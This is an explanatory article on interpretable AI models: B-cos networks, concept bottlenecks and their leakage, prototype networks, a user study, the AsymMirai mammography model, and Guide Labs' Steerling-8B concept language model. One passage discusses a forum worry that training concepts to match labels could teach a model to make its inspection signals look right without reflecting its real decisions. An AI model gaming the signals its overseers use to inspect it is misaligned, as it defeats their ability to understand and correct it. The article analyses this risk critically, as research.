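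An ordinary neuron's weighted sum can be written as ‖*w*‖ × ‖*x*‖ × cos θ, where ‖*w*‖ and ‖*x*‖ are the lengths of the weights and the input, and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the input has the same pattern as the weights and 0 when the two are unrelated. The B-cos version fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖*x*‖ × |cos θ|^B × (sign of cos θ)

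With B set to 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, while a cosine of 0.3 shrinks to 0.09. A neuron can produce a large output only if its weights closely resemble its input, so training pushes the weights to resemble what the network has to recognise.

The same formula can be rearranged as |cos θ|^(B−1) × (*w* · *x*), which is an ordinary weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a table of weights, and multiplying the tables of all the layers together leaves a single one:

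score = *W*(*x*) · *x*

For each photograph, *W*(*x*) holds one weight for each colour value. Multiplying a pixel's colour values by their weights gives the pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the score.

Many ordinary networks also collapse in this way. When only one sensor is hot, one of the warning-light network's two neurons is idle and the network reduces to x₁ + x₂. This sum is exact, but it doesn't show that the light has anything to do with disagreement. Böhle and colleagues accept that the collapsed weights of ordinary networks are accurate but usually unreadable. In a B-cos network, a picture of the weights tends to look like the object in the photograph. Böhle and colleagues also arranged nine photographs in a grid and checked whether the contributions to each class fell on the right photograph. B-cos networks scored close to perfect and beat every post-hoc method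 in the comparison.

The contributions are easy to misread, though, because changing the image also changes the weights applied to it. Take a single neuron with B = 2, weights (0, 1) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, all of it contributed by the second value. If the first value is deleted, the input becomes (0, 4), the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 4, so a pixel with zero contribution can still affect the score. The map correctly breaks down the score for one image, but finding the score for a different image requires running the network again.

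### What the designs cost in accuracy

A comparison between an interpretable model and an ordinary network is fair only if both are built from the same parts, because a better starting network can affect the results more than the interpretable layer does. Two recent papers make such comparisons for concept bottleneck models.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, took their concepts from a trained network rather than from experts. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the network, had GPT-4.1 name the features and mark which images contained them, and trained a new bottleneck on those labels. The method produced 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each concept cost about 16 cents, for a total of about $420.

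They also limited how many concepts each decision could use. To count them, they multiplied every concept score by its weight, ignored the signs, and found the smallest number of concepts that made up 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 9.5 of 10, so the count is three. Their strictest models averaged five concepts per decision.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead tried newer and stronger image networks under the bottleneck. The table gives accuracy except in its first row:

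| Task | Readable design | Readable model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays (typical error, lower is better) | Concept bottleneck, trained jointly, 2020 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck, trained jointly, 2020 | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately, 2020 | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Birds, cropped photographs | ProtoPNet with a ResNet-152 network, 2018 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
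| Birds | Bottleneck averaging five concepts, 2026 | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | Bottleneck averaging five concepts, 2026 | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | B-cos version of DenseNet-121, 2022 | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | Bottleneck averaging five concepts, 2026 | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories only | Bottleneck on a newer image network, 2026 | 96.1% | 96.6% |

The ProtoPNet row shows the worst of six results. With two older networks, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the original, and three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy. With longer training, the B-cos network matched its counterpart's 74.4%, though B-cos networks took up to 60% more time to train and run. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extended the method to networks that process graphs, such as molecules, and described the image versions as competitive.

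The best figures for concept bottlenecks have also risen. Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% on birds and 81.6% on all of ImageNet, where an earlier model, LaBo, had reached 84.0%.

So a readable design usually lowers an image model's accuracy by zero to seven percentage points, but it sometimes helps. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The jointly trained bottleneck was right 52% of the time and the ordinary network 37%. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

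Judged on accuracy alone, interpretable image models are in nearly as good a position as interpretable models for tabular data. But some of them stay accurate because they don't work the way their diagrams suggest.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score gives the final layer information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two species both have black wings. The network could score "black wings" at 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. A reader would take both scores as a yes, while the final layer could use the difference to tell the species apart.

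Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a neat way to expose it. They trained knee models with just one concept in the bottleneck. If the score carried only that concept, a model should do about as well as a calculation that starts from the radiologists' own rating of it. These are the typical errors for one of the ten concepts and for all of them together:

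| Source of the grade | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' ratings | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Model with parts trained separately | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Model trained jointly | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model hardly needed the other nine concepts because it had put almost everything it used to grade the knee into a single score with a misleading name. Training the parts separately avoided this, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of Koh's training methods that does what people want from a bottleneck. However, it also lowered accuracy on bird images by 6.5 points.

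The readable part of the separately trained model made a typical error of 0.16 when it was given the radiologists' ratings of all ten concepts (last column), but 0.44 when it was given the network's scores. Most of the model's error therefore arises in the step from X-ray to concept, which nobody can read.

Leakage also undermines manual corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a human correction supplies only the concept's intended meaning, so any extra information in the old score is lost and the model's answer can get worse. Koh's team had seen this in a knee model trained with λ at 0.01, where replacing the scores with the radiologists' ratings slightly increased the error.

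Researchers have since proposed several measures of leakage. The simplest, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, takes the model's accuracy and subtracts the best accuracy possible using only the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 75% and the model reaches 82%, seven percentage points come from leakage. This measure can miss leakage in a model that also predicts some concepts wrongly, because its accuracy may stay below 75%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and looks for cases where the second performs better. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one score for the surplus information that concepts carry about the answer and another for the surplus they carry about each other.

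These scores can be badly misleading when used alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the last two scores to four designs, with one training run each. On surplus information about the answer, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based bottleneck scored 0.002. The second score looks nearly perfect because that design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score is informative only after a causal test has shown that changing a concept changes the answer.

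The obvious way to stop leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. The model was highly accurate with decimal scores, which only leakage could explain, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded scores, as expected from chance. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may persist in any form of concept score. Rounded scores are still a network's guesses, and ten of them can form 1,024 patterns, so a network could in principle encode the species in its pattern of mistakes.

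Other repairs restore accuracy by letting the model carry more information, which tends to make the leakage worse. One replaces each concept's single number with a list of numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes this effect, and in the measurements above such a model scored 0.098, nearly twice the standard model's score. Another repair adds a side channel from the image to the answer for whatever the concepts leave out. Koh's team considered this and saw that if someone corrects "bone spur", the side channel may still carry the model's original evidence for a spur.

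Some papers defend leakage, such as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). When a list of concepts is incomplete, extra information can improve the answers, and its source may not matter to someone who only wants a good answer. But a radiologist who reads "bone spur: 0.7" and believes it refers to a bone spur should care a great deal about what information went into that score.

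### Concepts from the wrong place, and concepts that mean nothing

A model can score a concept correctly without using the part of the image that shows it. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to find which parts of a bird photograph determined each concept score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They add that heat maps may be unsuited to this, which is a reasonable worry because some heat-map methods produce much the same picture for a trained network as for one with random weights.

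The way this dataset was labelled gives a reason to expect the result, though. The original labels were inconsistent, so Koh's team had replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network can get such labels right by recognising a crow from any part of the photograph and outputting the labels assigned to crows. "Black wings" would then mean roughly "one of the species that usually have black wings", and the model would report black wings even for a rare white crow, which is when a reader would want the concept to be accurate.

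More recent models don't need human labels. They take a list of concepts from a language model and use a second network, trained on captioned pictures, to score how well each concept fits an image. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. The models still correctly classified more than 85% of photographs in the 100-category version of ImageNet.

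In these models, one table of weights turns the image network's numbers into concept scores, and another turns the concept scores into answers. Multiplying by two tables in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one, so the model is an ordinary classifier with labels attached to its intermediate arithmetic. Suppose the image network produces just two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the model scores "jurisprudentes" as *u* + *v* and "handle" as *u* − *v*. If the answer depends on *u*, the final layer can recover it by adding the two scores and halving the result, whatever the concepts are called.

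Tapli and colleagues addressed this by adding a step to the concept part that replaces negative numbers with zero. Meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts had begun to matter. But the model with meaningless concepts still reached around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The new step comes before the concept scores, so the two multiplications on either side of the scores can still merge into one. Tapli and colleagues also trained the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier, which recovered about three points, and they say the resulting models need further checks for leakage.

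De Santis and colleagues found another way that a model can be accurate with meaningless concepts. To save money, one well-known method labelled each concept only in photographs of the species it was supposed to describe. Learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the species, so a model with random words as concepts matched the ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two of them per decision. When the researchers labelled every concept in photographs of all species, accuracy fell sharply for both random and real words.

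Their own remedy, limiting the number of concepts, works up to a point. With three to five concepts per decision, real concepts gave clearly higher accuracy than random words on bird images. With ten or more, accuracy was about the same. Even with five, random words did far better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues conclude that the limit reduces leakage without eliminating it.

Their concepts at least refer to things in the pictures, whereas the lists that language models wrote for earlier methods included "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for skin lesions. Some of the explanations are also useful in the way the design promises. In one mistaken diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the largest contribution came from "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which weren't there. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the diagnosis. A doctor could do that without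 knowing anything about neural networks, but couldn't find out why the network had detected the nests.

### Prototypes that don't look alike to people

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the network's similarity scores matching what people see as similar. The scores are based on distances between lists of numbers that the network produces, and nothing guarantees that those distances match human judgement.

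Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this in two ways. First, they took a photograph of a bird that ProtoPNet had identified correctly because its head resembled a stored head. They then made changes to the photograph that were too small for people to see and were chosen to make the network find the head somewhere else. The network now reported a strong match between the stored head and the bird's stomach. It still named the correct species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

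Somebody has to construct an image like that on purpose, but the other experiment used a fault that could easily occur by accident. The researchers saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a hospital or museum collected images from two sources. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice, but ProtoPNet learned to use them. When the researchers showed it an uncompressed version of the same test photograph, the similarity scores dropped steeply. Throughout, the explanation showed a wing or a head, with no indication of compression.

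This is the asthma problem again, except that here a picture of a wing concealed the misleading pattern. In the additive model for pneumonia, the pattern appeared under its own name, and a doctor could delete it. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the flaw tolerable for birds, since an absurd match is easy to spot, but much more serious for medical scans, where people may not know what a sensible match looks like.

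Training on deliberately altered and compressed photographs made the networks more robust but less accurate. Another proposal, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and adds an explanation of each prototype afterwards. The added explanation may well help readers, but it is post-hoc, and ProtoPNet was meant not to need post-hoc explanations.

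### Whether the explanations help people

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations on people, which most developers of explanation methods do not do. They recruited 950 people online for 19 small studies of four methods. Three are interpretable by design: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The fourth, Grad-CAM, produces post-hoc heat maps for ordinary networks.

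In one task, people saw a bird photograph with the model's explanation and had to say whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species' names to stop people from relying on what they knew about birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
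|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct species out of four, when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. ProtoPNet's explanations contained some useful information, since people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones. But if a model is right 80% of the time, someone who accepted its predictions at the same rates as people shown ProtoPNet's explanations would be accepting a set that was about 85% right, and would reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

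Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they have just been told. The study doesn't prove that explanations *increased* trust in wrong answers, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging them.

The post-hoc heat map did best in the last row of the table, which counts against the idea that interpretable design guarantees understanding. The comparison is imperfect, because each method needed its own display and the researchers simplified some of them heavily. For example, ProtoTree can take ten decisions to reach a species, but participants had to make only the last two. That simplification should have helped ProtoTree, yet participants did little better than chance with it. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree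 correctly, so their difficulty was with the pictures rather than with decision trees in general. When they rated how similar a prototype was to a patch of the photograph, their ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

The participants were not bird experts, and each study had only 50 of them. An ornithologist might get more from a stored wing. But the participants liked having explanations regardless, which should worry a hospital. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as naming birds, and 11 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

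### Mirai and AsymMirai

Breast cancer screening is an important test case for these ideas. Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, uses a routine mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in each of the next five years. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, the developers trained Mirai on about 211,000 examinations of nearly 57,000 patients. One network processes each of the four standard images, and further layers combine the results, predict risk factors such as age and compute the risk for each year.

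Mirai at first performed well in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, with a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. This measure is like AUC but also accounts for how soon each woman develops cancer. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of only 0.63 in Mexican women. It was 0.55 on images from one make of machine, but there were so few cases that the difference between machines could be due to chance. A doctor would want to know why the model did worse in these women, but *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* describes Mirai as largely a black box and says it isn't clear why the model performs well when it does.

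Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, suspected that Mirai relied mainly on differences between a woman's left and right breasts. In 2024 they published AsymMirai in the journal *Radiology*. It keeps the part of Mirai that turns each image into a grid of numbers, but replaces the complicated layers after it with a simpler calculation. AsymMirai lines up the left and right breasts, measures how much the numbers differ at each location, and bases its risk estimate on the locations where they differ most. A radiologist can see those locations on the mammogram.

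The team compared the two models on about 210,000 mammograms from nearly 82,000 patients in Georgia, in the United States:

| AUC for predicting cancer | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The readable version, AsymMirai, scored 0.05 lower in both cases, and the differences were too large to put down to chance. In the one-year comparison, it would wrongly rank about five more of every hundred pairs in which one woman developed cancer and the other didn't. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the hospital uses the score. The loss matters a great deal if a low score means a longer wait until the next mammogram, but less if a radiologist examines every image anyway.

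Because AsymMirai shows the location behind its score, the researchers could check whether it pointed to the same tissue year after year. In 183 patients for whom it did, its AUC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.92. That group is small and carefully selected, so the figure needs confirming in new patients. Still, a doctor could use such a check to decide when to rely on the score, and Mirai offers nothing similar.

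AsymMirai is less successful as an explanation of Mirai. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. The other half might include the effects of anything that affects both breasts equally, such as dense tissue, which a left-right comparison tends to cancel out. Nobody can tell from AsymMirai whether these features account for Mirai's advantage, or why Mirai did worse in Mexico.

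AsymMirai, too, is interpretable only in its final step, which measures differences between numbers produced by Mirai's image network. The explanation "the left breast differs from the right here" accurately describes that step, but a radiologist who sees nothing unusual at the marked spot can't find out from the model what the difference is. It could be an early sign of cancer that people haven't learned to recognise, a fold of skin, or an artefact of the machine that took the picture.

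## Judging language models with a built-in concept layer

Language models, like AsymMirai, have a gap between what people can read and what the network computes. People can read the words of a prompt, but the model turns each word into a list of numbers and transforms the lists through dozens of layers before it predicts any text. A concept layer near the end could name those numbers, as a concept bottleneck does for an X-ray. But a chatbot has to write about anything, so it would probably need many more concepts than the ten that may be enough to grade a knee.

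The forerunners of this approach were concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs), which Chung-En Sun and colleagues published in 2025. CB-LLMs have a side channel for whatever their named concepts leave out. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe how these models are trained to keep information about the named concepts out of that channel. A classifier is trained to recover the concepts from the side channel, while the model is trained to make the classifier fail. If no information about sport remains there, the model has to use the named concept "sport" to write about it. This method covers only the named concepts, and it doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better classifier might still find it.

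The concept lists were also short. ChatGPT wrote them for particular datasets, such as reviews and news stories, and the concepts for news were categories like sport and business. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' technical report on a much larger attempt, describes such lists as far too narrow for a model that learns from web pages, code and scientific papers.

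### How Steerling-8B writes

Guide Labs released that larger attempt, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, had led the 2018 study in which some heat maps looked much the same for trained and random networks. Steerling has about eight billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to its training data.

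Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, while Steerling fills in blanks. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a blank marker, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks, predicts them all, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and repeats until the block is full. In "return the security deposit", it might fill in "deposit" before "security". Each prediction can use words on both sides within the block, but outside the block it can use only earlier blocks. The model can therefore reuse its calculations for finished blocks, which makes writing much faster. Guide Labs calls this method causal diffusion.

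Guide Labs chose this design for two reasons. Concepts usually span phrases rather than single tokens, and the model works on many tokens at once. The blank also gives the model a learned stand-in for "no word here", which ordinary language models lack and which helps with tracing an output to the prompt. To measure how much a prompt word mattered, the software gradually changes the blank's numbers into the word's numbers and adds up the effect on the output. But Guide Labs goes too far in stating that the model was trained on every state along this path, because training used only whole blanks and whole words, never mixtures of the two.

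### One token's score as a sum

After 32 layers, the network has a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model computes a score for every possible token directly from this list, by multiplying each number by a weight for that token and adding up the results. Steerling first rewrites the hidden state *h* as a sum of three parts:

*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

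The model has 33,732 known concepts, each with a name, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and each concept also has a direction, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The discovered part works the same way for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones. The remainder is whatever the known and discovered parts leave over.

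Since the last step only multiplies and adds, a concept's contribution to a token's score is

contribution = activation × (direction · token weights)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3.3, 1.8), and the weights for the token "deposit" are (2, 1). The score is 3.3 × 2 + 1.8 × 1 = 8.4. It might break down like this:

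| Part | Activation | Direction | Direction · weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant–landlord law (known) | 0.8 | (3, 1) | 7 | 5.6 |
| Banking (known) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 |
| An unnamed concept (discovered) | 0.6 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Remainder | – | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 8.4 |

Setting the first concept to zero lowers the score by exactly 5.6, to 2.8, and anyone can work this out without running the model again.

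The remainder guarantees that exactness by filling any gap. Guide Labs acknowledges in an appendix that the rebuilt hidden state is identical to the original. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model therefore gives the same output as it would without the concept layer. The same arithmetic could split an ordinary language model's final hidden state along any list of directions, even random ones, with a remainder making up the difference. Each part would still have exactly the predicted effect on the score. A causal test of this last step will therefore succeed whether or not the concept names are right. Steerling's advantage has to come from its training, which is supposed to keep the remainder small and make the names accurate.

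### Where the names come from

The names come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. An AI model, Mistral Small, tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. One passage about a Pokémon cartoon received tags such as "anime", "fishing techniques" and "lighthearted". The pipeline grouped 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages of training text.

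To test the names, Guide Labs first showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without showing them the label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second round, people rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted the words for 34 concepts. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of other, similar concepts 2.72 or less.

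This is good evidence that most of the names suit the words they describe, but it doesn't show that every passage has the right labels. On new passages, Mistral, again the judge, gave the labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present", though people gave slightly higher ratings in small samples.

Training links the known concepts to their labels by minimising four losses at once. The first is the error in predicting the hidden tokens. The second, the concept loss, compares the known concepts with the labels. Because the labels apply to whole passages rather than single tokens, a concept's activations across the tokens are combined into the probability that it appears at least once. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.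 The third, a reconstruction loss, trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the correct labels leave out. The fourth, an independence loss, penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts.

None of these losses rules out leakage. The token-prediction loss rewards any useful information in a concept's activation, even if that information has nothing to do with the concept's name. To limit this, the training program replaced the model's activations with the correct labels, as in the bottlenecks whose parts Koh and colleagues trained separately. It did this at least half the time for most of the training.

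Guide Labs tested how much this mattered in a small experiment, using Mistral to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. When the program kept replacing half of the activations, the average rating climbed to about 3.7. When it phased the replacements out early, the rating stalled near 2.6. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, so its concepts can lose much of their meaning without its writing getting noticeably worse. The final model phased out the replacements only in its last 150 billion tokens of training, and its rating held at 3.77.

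### How much the named concepts account for

According to Guide Labs, concepts supply 87.6% of Steerling's output and the remainder supplies 12.4%. The company calculates this share from the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring their signs:

share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

In the "deposit" example, the named concepts and the unnamed one together account for (6.6 + 1.2) / 8.4, or 93%, and the named concepts alone account for 79%. If the named concepts had contributed 1.0 and the unnamed one 6.8, the combined share would still have been 93%. The 87.6% is therefore only an upper limit on what the named concepts contribute. The "over 84%" in the February announcement also covers both kinds of concept.

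Nobody chose what the discovered concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names them afterwards by looking at the tokens they promote. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. On the company's own coherence score, most discovered concepts fall between about 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. The discovered concepts take part in the computation, but their names are post-hoc explanations, like those of sparse autoencoder features.

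Large contributions that cancel can also inflate the concepts' share. If the known concepts add 10, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the total score is 2. Half of that comes from the remainder, but the formula still gives the concepts a 95% share.

A more serious problem is that the model's choice depends on differences between scores, but the formula covers only one score at a time. Suppose the prompt is "6 × 7 =" and the concept "arithmetic" adds 5 to the scores of both "42" and "41". The concept could account for most of the score of "42" but none of the difference between the two scores. A better measure would compare the chosen token with the runner-up and report the named concepts separately.

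Guide Labs's own example has this weakness. Someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. For one passage of the answer, the top concepts are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the passage is about and how it is written, but they don't explain why the model recommended diversifying. The company acknowledges that its concept library consists mostly of topics and expects later versions to improve on it.

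The remainder was a late addition. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a stricter design that had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs at about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text from four options, the model scored about 36% with a remainder and about 31% without one. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance when the remainder was removed. The company decided that this loss was too large and kept the remainder.

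Removing the remainder from the finished model did much less harm, with the February announcement reporting only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because Steerling's training randomly deleted 10%, and later 30%, of the remainder, so the model learned to work without it. But multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a loss of quality, so the company should also publish the change in token-prediction loss.

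### Whether the concepts are causes

The concept layer comes after 32 ordinary layers, so it can show that the concept "tenant–landlord law" raised the score of "deposit", but not how the earlier layers activated that concept. Ismail and colleagues trace each concept's activation back to words in the prompt. This can show that "landlord" and "lease" activated the concept, but not what the layers in between did with those words. Guide Labs states that it does not claim the entire model is understandable, but the February announcement's promise to "explain every token" could easily be misread as that claim.

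*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post reacting to the release, raises a related worry. Its writer suspects that training the concepts to match labels could make them look right without affecting the model's decisions. The writer calls this the "Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model could learn to make those signals look good, and they would then no longer reveal anything. The writer is tentative and asks interpretability researchers for corrections.

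The worry is mistaken about the last step, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. It is more plausible for the layers below. Suppose those layers first select "deposit" and then activate "tenant–landlord law" because passages about deposits often have that label. The concept would still add 5.6 to the score, but it would be a by-product of the decision rather than the reason for it. The discovered concepts and the remainder might also contain enough information to predict "deposit" without that concept.

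Researchers could set the named concept to zero in the concept layer alone, across thousands of tokens, and count how often the model's output token changes. They could then compare that count with the result of removing other concepts with equally large contributions. They could also replace the concept activations with the correct labels, as researchers have done to expose leakage in image models.

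Guide Labs has a partial answer to the post in its technical report, which separates "causal faithfulness" from "semantic faithfulness". If a concept called "sports" also carried information about gender, the reported effect of the concept on the output would be correct, but the concept's name would be incomplete. Guide Labs treats this leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness and uses the labels and the independence loss to limit it. However, that loss detects only linear relationships between the known and discovered parts, and it doesn't test whether the "sports" concept represents sports.

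Guide Labs also argues that its explanations are less arbitrary than post-hoc ones. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model, whereas every Steerling model would use the same list of named concepts. But two training runs could still give the concept "Banking" different contributions to the same token. Training two small models from different random starts and comparing their explanations would show how stable the explanations are.

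### Tracing text to the training data

The software looks for training text similar to the model's output, although Guide Labs promised in its February announcement to trace output to the training data that "drove the output". It averages the hidden states for a passage the model has written, converts the result into the format that the labelling model used for the training passages, and retrieves the closest matches from about 11 billion passages. The search itself works well. When Guide Labs looked up 1,000 passages from the index, the original was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

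Guide Labs says in the technical report that this measures similarity, not causation. If the model repeats a false claim it learned from one odd web page, the closest matches could all be accurate articles on the same topic. A publisher who wanted to know whether its articles had influenced an answer would need to know how the answer would change without them, and the company considers that impractical to calculate at this scale.

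### Steering the model with its concepts

Steering means strengthening or weakening a concept to change what the model writes. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested it on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. A Mistral model scored how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

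The technical report adds an important comparison, which is simply asking for the concept in the prompt. It gives these results for 72 concepts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean combines them and is low if either is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
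| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after additional training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. After the main training, steering had no effect on about a third of the concepts, however strongly the researchers applied it. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised steering's combined score to about what prompting had achieved before, though prompting might have improved too.

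These results show that people can control Steerling through its concepts, but they are weak evidence that its explanations are accurate. The method adds a concept's direction to the hidden state in the layers below the concept layer, so it relies on the part of the network that nobody can read. The additional training rewarded the model for using words typical of a concept when that concept was added. A model can learn to write about publishing on command even if the concept "publishing" plays little part in its ordinary decisions.

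To weaken the concept of academic and commercial publishing, the researchers subtracted its direction. The scores of "ISBN" and "Publisher" fell as intended, but those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" rose because their weights pointed the opposite way. The company now subtracts the direction only from words that the concept promotes. This makes steering cleaner, but it means that suppressing a concept does not remove all of its contribution.

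### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs argues that adding a concept layer worsens performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of the model's size. To test this, it trained models with 10 million to 5 billion weights, not counting the concept layer. Some generated text from left to right and others filled in blanks, and the company trained both kinds with and without a concept layer. It compared the lowest loss that each of these four types reached with a given amount of compute.

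The concept models had somewhat higher losses than the ordinary models, and the gap didn't grow. But the evidence covers a narrower range than the company's phrase "three orders of magnitude of compute" suggests. Compute varied by a factor of about 17 among the ordinary models and about 31 among the concept models, and the two ranges share only about a factor of ten. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, and the comparison includes no ordinary model of that size.

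The curves also differ in slope. Among models that fill in blanks, the lowest loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.053 without the concept layer and compute^−0.072 with it, so the concept models improved faster. Guide Labs attributes this to a handicap in its smallest models, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the weights, compared with about 4% in Steerling. That explanation is reasonable, and the results give no sign that the layer's harm to performance grows with compute, but they can't establish that it stays constant either.

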